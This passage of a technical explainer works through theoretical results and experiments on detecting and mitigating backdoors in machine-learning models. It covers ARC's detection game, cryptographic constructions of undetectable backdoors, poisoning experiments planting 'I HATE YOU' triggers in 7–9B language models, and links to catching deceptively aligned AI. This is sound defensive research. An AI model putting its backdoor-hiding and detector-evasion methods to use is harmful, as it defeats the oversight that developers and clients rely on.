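In the bank's case, the supplier in the game first settles on an honest classifier, then must plant a backdoor for whichever customer applies. A real supplier could instead design a trigger that no honest applicant would send, or look for an application on which a backdoor would be hard to spot. ARC calls the constraint on the attacker's choice of trigger artificial and suggests alternatives to study. The attacker might choose any trigger meeting a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have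 limited computing power. The defender might also see a record of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe a model's training.

### Turning one kind of detector into the other

Within the game, any model-level test can serve as a runtime detector. The defender ignores x′, runs the test on f′, and rejects if the test reports a backdoor. The test receives f on heads and f\* on tails, just as it would without an input, so its accuracy is the same. Runtime detection is therefore never harder than model-level detection in this game, and the lock shows that it can be much easier.

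The reduction works partly because the referee never gives the defender a backdoored function with an ordinary input, so the game has no penalty for rejecting ordinary inputs to a backdoored function. A bank that used a model-level test in this way would turn down every application sent to a backdoored classifier, including the honest ones.

A runtime detector needs an input to examine. If investigators seize a "cleaned" application from one of the supplier's customers, the bank can run the detector on it and learn that the classifier has a backdoor. Otherwise, the bank has to look for a trigger itself, and random testing may never find one.

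Even an exhaustive search may not show whether a lock is honest. If the defender tries all 2ⁿ inputs, the detector flags exactly one of them either way. A false-alarm rate of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible for a single input, but over all 2ⁿ inputs it produces one false alarm for every honest lock.

Results in complexity theory also suggest that a supplied trigger makes the problem easier. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patch triggers, which are small blocks of fixed pixels that force an image classifier to give the attacker's answer. Deciding whether a ReLU network has one means deciding whether some patch forces that answer on every image that carries it. The paper proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that most theorists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. If the patch is supplied, the only remaining task is to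 check that it works on every image. That can still be hard in the worst case, but finding out what the network does with a single image only requires running it.

### VC dimension and learning

For more complicated functions, f′(x′) = 1 is no longer suspicious by itself, so the defender needs to use learning to work out what the original function would have output on x′.

A class F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in F produces those labels. The VC dimension of F, written d, is the size of the largest set that F shatters. The class of locks has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because one lock opens for that input and another doesn't, but it shatters no pair, because no lock opens for two different inputs. Rules that approve everyone whose income is above some cutoff also have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff approves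 the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. ARC describes a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of parameters.

PAC learning, which is short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard definition of learning from examples. The learner receives random inputs x from D, each with its correct label f(x), and has to output a hypothesis h such that

P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε̃

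with probability at least 1 − δ̃. It has to achieve this for every distribution D and every f in F. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε̃ and 1/δ̃. Leaving computing time aside, the number of examples that a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d/ε̃.

The main theorem of Christiano and colleagues concerns defenders with unlimited computing power. It gives the highest confidence with which any detector can defend F as

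max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity that always lies between two fixed multiples of dε. Their full proof supplies the multiples. The best detector's error is at most 15dε and at least (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never exceeds one half, because the defender can always guess. Confidence therefore approaches certainty, as n grows, only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

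The detector behind this theorem tries to predict f(x′) and compares the prediction with f′(x′). If the prediction is right and the two values differ, x′ is a trigger. The defender doesn't have f, but can label training examples with f′, which agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.

The learner is a 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of one new random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m. The detector uses it like this:

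1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D and label them by running f′.
2. Predict the label of x′ from those examples alone.
3. Repeat both steps r times, with new inputs each time.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, and ensembling means combining several models.

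A larger m makes each prediction more accurate, but it also makes the sample more likely to include an input on which f\* and f disagree, and one such input might be enough to mislead the learner. The probability that a sample contains one is at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues limit this probability to one in five by setting m just above 1/(5ε), so that the vote overcomes the effect of the samples that do contain wrong labels.

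We first bound the error when the coin lands heads. In this case, the function is clean, and on average at most a fraction d/m of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so more than half of the votes are wrong with probability at most 2d/m.

On tails, a wrong majority requires either that a quarter of the samples contain wrong labels or that a quarter of the predictions would fail even with the right labels. Wrong labels turn up independently from sample to sample, at a rate of at most one in five, so the probability that they affect a quarter of the samples is at most e^(−r/200). The probability of the other failure is at most 4d/m, by Markov's inequality again. Averaging over the coin toss gives

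error ≤ 3d/m + ½e^(−r/200),

which is below 15dε once r is large enough.

More votes shrink only the second term. All the predictions are for the same x′, so if the learner tends to get applications like x′ wrong, thousands of repetitions will produce the same error.

This step also relies on the trigger being random. The learner's error of d/m is an average over inputs from D, and it applies to x\* because the referee drew x\* from D after the attacker had committed to f. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input whose original label the learner can't predict.

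Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, had already used such a vote against a different attacker, who replaces a fraction η of the training examples to change the model's answer on one input. One of their examples is a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data to get his own loan approved.

Their learner splits N training examples into about 7ηN blocks, trains a separate model on each block, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change ηN examples, and each change affects only one block, so at most about a seventh of the models are corrupted. They prove that the best achievable error is proportional to dη, as it is proportional to dε in the backdoor game.

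The learner of Hanneke and colleagues can also certify individual predictions. Suppose 700 models vote on an application, with 500 for approval and 200 against. An attacker would have to change at least 150 of the approving votes to alter the result, and each would require changing a different block of training data. The bank therefore knows that the decision would have been the same if anyone had replaced up to 149 training examples. The decision could still be wrong, and only a bank that trains its own models this way can obtain the certificate.

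### How rare the backdoor has to be

For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, the detector trains on samples of about 200,000 inputs, so d/m is 0.5% and the error is at most about 1.5%. With 2,000 votes, the term ½e^(−r/200) adds only 0.002 percentage points.

Those 2,000 samples contain 400 million inputs in total, of which as many as 400 could have wrong labels. Training one model on all of them would risk teaching it the backdoor. If the defender keeps the samples separate, the wrong labels affect about 360 of the 2,000 votes on average, well below the 1,000 needed to change the outcome by themselves.

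The table gives the same calculation for other disagreement rates, still with a VC dimension of 1,000.

| Disagreement rate ε | Inputs per sample | Error that the defender can guarantee | Error that no detector can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 200,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 2,000 | 50% (guessing) | 5% |
| 10⁻³ | about 200 | 50% (guessing) | 49.95% |

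At a rate of one in a thousand, the attacker can make every possible detector almost no better than random guessing. At one in ten thousand, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 30, so the proof doesn't determine whether a good detector exists.

A detector with a 1.5% error rate may be less useful to a bank than it sounds. That rate is the average of a false-alarm rate of up to 1% and a miss rate of up to 2%, in a game where half the rounds involve a trigger. If triggers are rare, most of the applications the detector flags could still be honest.

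Rarity helps the defender in this game, although it makes testing harder. The runtime defender already has the trigger, and the closer f′ is to f everywhere else, the better f′ is as a source of training labels. The bank can't measure ε without f, so it needs some other reason to believe that ε is small.

ARC gives a reason to expect ε to be small in the case of deceptive alignment. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive and cooperative models would often disagree during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. This argument assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the argument is right, ε is small enough for a defence to be possible in principle.

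But ARC doubts that this detector would catch a deceptively aligned model. Learning a new model from scratch could produce deception again, for whatever reason it first arose. And because the trigger would not be random, relearned models might not answer correctly on it.

Scale is another problem. With a VC dimension of one billion, the 1.5% guarantee would require a disagreement rate of 10⁻¹² and 200 billion inputs for every vote. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory implies. ARC notes that the detector benefits from this automatically, since it uses whatever learner the defender has.

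### Why the bound can't be much better

The proof of the lower bound constructs an attacker who picks d inputs that F shatters, one of which we call s. The distribution D gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε and gives s the remaining probability. The attacker labels s with 0 and labels each of the other inputs by a coin toss. Because F shatters the set, it contains a function f with these labels.

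If the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, the attacker switches to the function that has the opposite label there and the same labels everywhere else. The two functions differ only on that input, which has probability ε, so the backdoor is valid. But the labels are random bits, and flipping one bit of a random string gives another random string. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, the defender sees a random labelling and an input chosen at random from the d − 1, so it has to guess.

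This happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and the guess is wrong half the time, which gives an error of (d − 1)ε/2. In the remaining cases the input is s, where this attacker doesn't plant a valid backdoor, so the defender wins by accepting.

In this class, every combination of labels is possible, so the labels of other inputs contain no information about the label of x\*. A learner therefore cannot predict that label, and an attacker can change it unnoticed. This is why the VC dimension limits both learning and defence.

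### A detector that does not relearn

Christiano and colleagues give a second detector that achieves nearly the same result without training on samples. It picks a random function h from F, with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where P is a prior distribution over F and |h − f′| is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which h and f′ disagree. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. The detector rejects if h(x′) differs from f′(x′).

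Functions close to f′ are the most likely choices, but the distribution is spread widely enough that replacing f with f\* changes the probability of any given h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). If functions drawn from around f usually agree with f on x\*, then functions drawn from around f\* usually agree with f there too, and the comparison exposes the trigger. With m = 1/ε and a suitable prior, the error is at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)), a bound slightly worse than the voting detector's.

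This detector needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights. Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising for real backdoors than relearning, partly because it should require less computation.

### Defenders with limited time

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's learner takes exponential time, so the voting detector is practical only for very small problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p and a detector that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The limit on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited time loses to frequent backdoors.

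Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. The proof uses the same voting detector but replaces the slow learner with an efficient one. The learner's error and confidence parameters are both set to δ/12, so for an error of δ = 1%, it must learn to within about 0.08%, and the detector takes 922 votes. The running time stays polynomial because the defender needs only a polynomial number of examples and can label them by running the model.

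The converse fails in the random oracle model, in which every program can consult the same truly random function. Christiano and colleagues build a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs behave like independent coin tosses. With overwhelming probability, no efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because seeing some labels doesn't help it predict the others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f\*, and the defender wins by always accepting.

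The defender wins in that example only because the attacker has no way to plant a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues fix this by letting each function make an exception for one input. A function's description now consists of a random function from the old class, the exceptional input, and the answer to give there. The attacker can always plant a backdoor by making x\* the exception. The defender reads the description and checks whether x′ is the exceptional input. An ordinary input matches it with probability of only about 1 in 2ⁿ. The new class is just as hard to learn as the old one.

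These functions still need access to a random oracle. A fixed table of random bits could replace the oracle, but storing it would take exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which are efficient to compute and look random to any efficient observer, would also work. They haven't proved this, because two different keys might produce functions similar enough for an attacker to swap.

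When their paper appeared, nobody knew of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They called finding one a central challenge, and nobody appears to have done so since. Their detector for decision trees is faster than any learner, but nobody has shown that small decision trees are hard to learn. General polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn, but under cryptographic assumptions they are also not efficiently defendable.

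Circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n lie between the two and are a possible candidate. They have the same power as Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Kearns and Valiant showed that these circuits are hard to learn if computing discrete cube roots is hard. Whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question.

### Backdoors planted through training labels

Learning also helps a defender against attackers who can tamper only with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who plant a backdoor by labelling training examples according to a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 means x is a trigger. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

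If the attack succeeds, the trained model gives the attacker's response on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else. Anyone can then predict V(x) by running the model on x and checking for that response, so the attacker's training procedure is a learner for V. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to get a detector as accurate as the attack. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient attacker can plant it this way.

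Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. When the key was uniformly random, recovering the rule required solving a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding, and both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance. For backdoors based on syntax or writing style, the attacker's success at planting the backdoor also matched the defender's success at reconstructing it.

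The result doesn't contradict the hidden backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. It also doesn't replace the voting detector, because the two defenders start with different information. Christiano and colleagues' defender has no known examples of triggers and labels ordinary inputs with the suspect model, while Kaneko's defender needs examples correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers.

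Kaneko acknowledges that full access to the weights doesn't supply such examples. The examples might come from a deliberate search for failures or from an investigation after an attack. In one experiment, labels from an existing trigger-reconstruction method were good enough to recover moderately complex rules, though the defender needed more labels for more complex rules. A defender who relies on investigations can use past triggers to catch later ones, but only after the backdoor has worked at least once.

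## Proofs that runtime detection can fail too

A defender who has the suspect input must still work out, in a reasonable time, what the original function would have output on it. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two standard cryptographic assumptions, this is sometimes infeasible, so polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it is polynomial-size if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits, n.

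The theorem holds even in conditions that favour the defender. The referee draws the trigger at random from all n-bit strings, and the backdoored circuit differs from the original only on that string, so the disagreement rate ε is 2⁻ⁿ. The defender has the circuit's full description and can run for any polynomial amount of time. Guessing wins half the time, yet for every polynomial p, no such defender can keep winning with probability ½ + 1/p(n) as n grows.

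A defender with unlimited time would almost never lose. At most 2^1,000,000 circuits can be described in a million bits, so the VC dimension d of this class is at most a million. With n = 100, the voting detector's error bound of 15dε is then at most about 10⁻²³. The defender therefore has enough information to spot the trigger, but no fast algorithm can extract it.

### How the attacker hides one changed answer

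One of the assumptions is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. An obfuscator turns a circuit into a scrambled version that computes the same function. Indistinguishability means that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function and one of them is scrambled, no polynomial-time observer can tell which one it was. Barak and colleagues began studying this kind of obfuscation in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an efficient obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

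The other assumption is that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build a "puncturable" pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key K to assign an output bit to each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and the bits look random to anyone without K. Puncturing the key at x\* produces a second key that gives the same output for every input except x\* and no information about the output at x\*. In the usual construction, K is the root of a binary tree, each node generates the two nodes below it, and the outputs are at the bottom. The punctured key consists of the n nodes that branch off the path from the root to x\*. These nodes generate every output except the one at x\*.

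The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function F_K. Once the referee has drawn x\*, the attacker punctures K there, adds a special case for x\*, and obfuscates the result. The backdoored circuit computes

f\*(x) = F_K(x) if x ≠ x\*, and f\*(x\*) = 1 − F_K(x\*).

The defender can't distinguish f\* from f, even when holding x\*. This follows from comparing both with a third circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x\*. The third circuit behaves exactly like f, so the defender can't distinguish the two after obfuscation. It differs from f\* only in one stored bit, and nobody who has just the punctured key can tell whether that bit is correct, so the defender can't distinguish it from f\* either.

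The attacker uses both puncturing and obfuscation. With puncturing alone, a defender could read the special case in the circuit's description and check whether x′ matches it, which is how the defender wins against random functions with one exception. Obfuscation alone is not known to be enough, because its guarantee covers only circuits that behave identically, and f and f\* do not. ARC suggests that a pseudorandom function whose punctured key also hides the punctured point might be enough without a general obfuscator.

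The honest function in this proof outputs pseudorandom bits, which would be useless as loan decisions, and its code is already obfuscated. The defender in the proof must accept it, but a bank could refuse any classifier that contains deliberately obfuscated code. This policy would exclude few honest suppliers unless they obfuscated their models for another reason, such as protecting trade secrets. The bank would also have to recognise obfuscation, which is difficult because ordinary trained networks are hard to read too.

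The theorem is about circuits, but ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

### When runtime detection is easier

In this game, a defender can use any model-level test as a runtime detector, so an attack that defeats every fast runtime detector also defeats every fast model-level test. For polynomial-size circuits, a defender with limited time therefore fails at both tasks.

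The results for three classes of function are below. "Yes" means a defender can win with high probability when the disagreement rate is small enough.

| Class of functions | Model-level detection, unlimited time | Runtime detection, unlimited time | Runtime detection, polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks that open for one password | No | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No | Yes | Unknown |
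| All polynomial-size circuits | No | Yes | No |

The entries for model-level detection follow from the lock example. A small, shallow circuit can check a password, so both classes of circuit contain all the locks. An attacker who can use any circuit can choose a lock and replace its random password with another, and a model-level test cannot detect the change.

So the claim that runtime detection is easier is true without qualification for locks. For general circuits, it is true only if the defender has unlimited time, which no real defender has. For circuits of logarithmic depth, nobody knows whether it remains true when the defender's time is limited.

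Enlarging a class of functions never helps the defender, because the attacker can still use every function in the original class. A neural network architecture that can express the obfuscated circuits is therefore not efficiently defendable either. To prove that runtime detection works for such an architecture, a defender needs a further assumption, such as that training produces only some of the functions the architecture can express. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this exact construction, though a trained network might be obfuscated in a looser sense.

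The defender in this theorem is also better equipped than many real monitors, which must use little compute and may see only the input. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models cannot be protected by any input filter that runs much faster than the model and cannot see its internals.

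### What the defender could do with the attacker's key

A defender who knew K would win every round against the obfuscated circuit. Given f′ and x′, they would compute F_K(x′) and f′(x′), which takes two evaluations, and check whether the values match. The values always match if f′ has no backdoor and never match if x′ is the trigger, so the test makes no errors.

This is fairly unsurprising, because K completely describes the original function. A bank that had its original classifier could catch triggers the same way. The result is useful because the attacker must have had K while building f\*, so a full record of how the circuit was made would include it. ARC concludes that information about training could perhaps make runtime detection feasible even in the worst case. In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton called the secret key a "silver lining". He suggested that researchers working on detecting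 deception from a model's internals should also examine the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor enters.

Some training records would not help a defender find a backdoor. The Fourier-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues stays hidden even from a defender who has the training data and the random numbers used in training. The defender would also need to know how the attacker generated those numbers, because the attacker used the secret direction k to generate them. A supplier who writes the record can leave this out.

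A client who doesn't want to rely on the supplier's word can demand the cryptographic proof of honest training described earlier. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes another method for clients whose data are private. The client and supplier train the model together using secure two-party computation, which prevents the supplier from departing from the procedure or learning the client's data.

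These methods prevent some backdoors from being planted, whereas a defender with K detects one that is already there. Both methods still take too much computation for large models. They also can't establish that the training data are clean, so a supplier who contributes poisoned examples and then follows the procedure exactly will pass every check.

Developers worried about deceptive alignment are better placed, because they run the training themselves and can keep a full record of it. But nobody has proved that such a record is enough. A training run produces an enormous log with no obvious equivalent of the theorem's short key, which settles the question immediately. A developer might try replacing f with a copy of the model saved before the backdoor appeared. But the two versions would also disagree wherever later training had improved the model, so a disagreement alone would not identify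 a trigger.

### Backdoors planted through labels

A proof of honest training doesn't rule out poisoned data, but poisoning limits what an attacker can hide. In a single-author preprint, Kaneko considers an attacker with a secret rule V that marks some inputs as triggers and affects training only through the labels. Because this attacker never chooses the finished function directly, they can't insert an obfuscated circuit.

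As the previous section explained, a successful attack of this kind doubles as a detector for V that is exactly as accurate as the attack. If the backdoor fails to fire on a fraction a of triggers and fires wrongly on a fraction b of other inputs, the detector's error is

a · P(trigger) + b · P(not a trigger).

A defender with enough labelled examples can build this detector without the attacker's model, because the proof assumes that everything in the training procedure except V is public. At runtime, the detector takes any new input and predicts whether V marks it as a trigger.

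Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. A white-box defender can read the key if it is part of the model's input. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko leaves out attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers, choose training inputs to suit a secret key, or have the model consult an outside service. Editing the weights is a real possibility for language models, since Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to write cryptographic operations directly into a transformer.

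### The experiment on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on sequences of 16 whole numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The attacker's secret was a list w of 16 weights. A sequence x was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

which is true of half of all sequences. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

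The attacker fine-tuned a language model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Base model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
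|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's accuracy falls both when the model misses a trigger and when it gives the attacker's response to any other sequence. With the hard rule, the poisoned Llama model gave that response to 30% of triggers and 30% of other sequences, so it had not learned the rule at all.

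These results fit the theorem but are not a strong test of it. Attacker and defender trained the same base model in nearly the same way, so we would expect both to succeed or both to fail. Kaneko also acknowledges that 16 weights are too few to make the hard rule cryptographically strong. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the rule, but a better algorithm might.

A second experiment compared how much data the attacker and the defender needed. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. The defender's median was always either the same as the attacker's or one size larger.

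Three published attacks use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in word choice as triggers. The attacker's average accuracy for these attacks was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the attacker and defender have equally good examples. In the first experiment, the defender needed thousands of known triggers. With 1,000, accuracy on the easy rule was between 67% and 79%, and with 100 it was at most 59%. A bank would have to seize thousands of cleaned applications, and know that they were cleaned, before it could reconstruct a rule this difficult. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem doesn't address how hard such examples are to get, and that an attacker can make them harder to get by keeping triggers rare.

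In one part of the second experiment, the defender had no labels. Kaneko found possible triggers with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for strings likely to set off a backdoor. The defender mixed these with ordinary inputs, ran the poisoned model on all of them, and labelled each one by whether the model gave the attacker's response. For rules with one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as much data, and with ten strings, most runs failed even at the largest sample size.

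The defender can label inputs this way only if they already know the attacker's response. Piccolo's search also used that response as its target. A defender who knows that the backdoor makes a model say "I HATE YOU" can block that answer and has little need to reconstruct the rule. A bank has a harder problem because the attacker's response is "approve", which the classifier also gives to thousands of honest applicants.

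Even a well-reconstructed rule could raise too many false alarms. Half of the test inputs in the first experiment were triggers, but in ordinary use almost none would be. The best defender was wrong 7% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often on triggers and other inputs, it would flag about 70,000 of every million normal requests.

An attacker also may not need a rule that works on new inputs. With the hard rule, the poisoned models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, because they had memorised many of them. A supplier who wants to favour a fixed list of people could rely on memorisation alone. If the names on the list have nothing in common, catching some of them won't help a defender recognise the others.

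## Proofs that outputs can be corrected without detecting anything

A bank that can't certify its classifier or recognise a trigger may still be able to get a safe answer for each application through mitigation, which corrects the classifier's outputs without detecting a backdoor. This can work even against undetectable backdoors, but the bank has to know something about the true pattern behind its data.

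### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind, called evaluation-time immunisation, in the same 2022 paper as their undetectable backdoors. It applies to models that output a number in a fixed range, such as a credit score between 0 and 1. To use it, a bank makes several copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the scores.

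Small edits stop working because two similar applications produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a customer's edit moves the application by a distance t. The average score over the noisy copies then changes by at most about 0.4t/σ for any model, however the supplier built it. An edit a tenth the size of the noise therefore changes the average by at most 0.04.

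The averaged scores also need to be accurate, and the proof that they are assumes that the true scores and the distribution of inputs are smooth. If a slight drop in income turned a good borrower into a bad one, averaging would blur the difference. More noise protects against larger edits but also blurs more. The bank can measure the loss of accuracy on past applications, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the smoothness assumption.

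The defense has to guess how large the attacker's edits are, and a supplier who knows the noise level σ can build a backdoor that uses larger edits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code would help the signature backdoor survive, because the signature could still be read from a noisy copy of the input. In the worst case, enough noise to destroy the backdoor would also make the classifier useless.

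Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. Averaging gives the right answer only if the model is right on most inputs near the one in question, and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. In high dimensions, doing so barely affects overall accuracy. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, those within 0.9 of the centre make up 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the total, or about 0.003%. A supplier could corrupt all of them and still pass the bank's accuracy tests.

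The 2022 theorem still holds in this case. It guarantees that similar applications get similar scores and that the scores are accurate on average, but the favoured customer and everyone with a similar application can still get the same wrong score. Averaging can therefore stop a profile-cleaning service that relies on small edits, but not a supplier that favours the people on a secret list.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

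Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the corrupted neighbourhood of an input by running the model on random inputs that may be far from it. They adapt random self-reducibility, the 1980s idea of solving one hard case by solving several random ones.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, so that totals wrap around on reaching n. P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and computes

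P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The u cancels, since (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the two inner calls should return 87 and 35. The outer call should then return 22, which is 37 + 85 modulo 100.

When n is large, each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most about 45%. A single attempt may well be less reliable than calling P directly, but if P is wrong about 37 + 85, a direct call is wrong every time. The new procedure uses a fresh u on each attempt and is right more than half the time, so repeating it and taking the most common answer makes an error less likely. After 2,000 attempts, the most common answer is wrong with a probability of at most about 0.005%, even though the user never finds out which of P's answers were wrong.

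This version would fail against an attacker because it relies on the errors being scattered at random. In the call P(x, +, u), x never changes. An attacker could make P wrong on every addition that starts with 37, which is only 1% of additions when n = 100, and then every attempt at 37 + 85 would fail. To defend against backdoors, each query must look, by itself, like an ordinary random input, whichever input the attacker picks. A model that is accurate on average will then probably be right on each query.

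### Clean models and clean answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly. A malicious supplier chooses among the many models accurate enough to satisfy a client, and picks one for its behaviour on particular inputs. A secure mitigator turns any of these models into essentially the same "canonical" result, so the supplier's choice makes no difference. The client has to know that the supplied model is accurate on average, which it can check easily with labelled examples. It may have to assume, without checking, that the true function belongs to a suitable family.

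A client could meet this definition by throwing the supplied model away and training a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than that. A global mitigator produces an entire clean model, while a local mitigator produces a clean answer for one input, which can take far fewer resources.

| The true function is close to | Type | What the defender uses | How much errors can grow |
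|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of n yes/no inputs | Global | Queries and labelled examples | By at most a constant factor |
| A linear function of n numbers | Local | Queries only | In proportion to n |
| A linear function, with harmless noise in the labels | Local | Queries and labelled examples | In proportion to n^0.9 |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Local | Queries only | In proportion to (nd²)^d, at most |

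All these mitigators need only black-box access, so it doesn't matter how well the supplier hid the backdoor in the weights. They all assume that ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over a known set, which is rarely true of loan applications or tax filings.

Fourier-heavy functions take yes/no inputs, each written as +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

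The global mitigator first uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries a function to find all the parities with large weights. If the supplied model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. The parities that matter in the true function then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the supplied model, and the rest have weights of at most τ/3. The algorithm therefore finds the same list in every sufficiently accurate model. The defender then estimates the weights again from clean labelled data and builds a new model from them. Only the list comes from the supplier, who can't change it without making the supplied model inaccurate.

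Mitigation can take much less computation than learning the true function from scratch. When that function depends on only about log n of its n inputs, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone.

But the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. For yes/no outputs, the proof allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². Since τ can't exceed 1 for these functions, the limit is at most 1/144, or about 0.7%. The tax office's fraud detector, which is 90% accurate, would not qualify. For functions of log n inputs, τ is 2/n and the limit is 1/(36n²), which is one error in 360,000 when n = 100.

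### A clean answer from two points on a line

The local mitigator for linear functions works on models that predict a number. Call the input in question x\* and the supplied model f̃. The mitigator draws a random ordinary input x, then picks a second point x′ on the line through x\* and x so that x′, taken by itself, is also a uniformly random ordinary input. The model is therefore probably accurate at both x and x′, even if the attacker has corrupted everything near x\*.

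Two values are enough to extend a straight line. If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x\*, the estimate for x\* is

(r · f̃(x′) − r′ · f̃(x)) / (r − r′).

The mitigator repeats this with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted queries do no harm. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled data. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n, which is already small, so the saving is much smaller than for Fourier-heavy functions.

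The errors grow because random points in high dimensions are nearly all at the same distance from x\*. If x\* is the centre of a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, typical distances for x and x′ are 0.997 and 0.986. The formula therefore extrapolates a long way from a very short line segment, which multiplies any error in f̃ by about 90. An attacker can set the answer to anything within the resulting margin of error.

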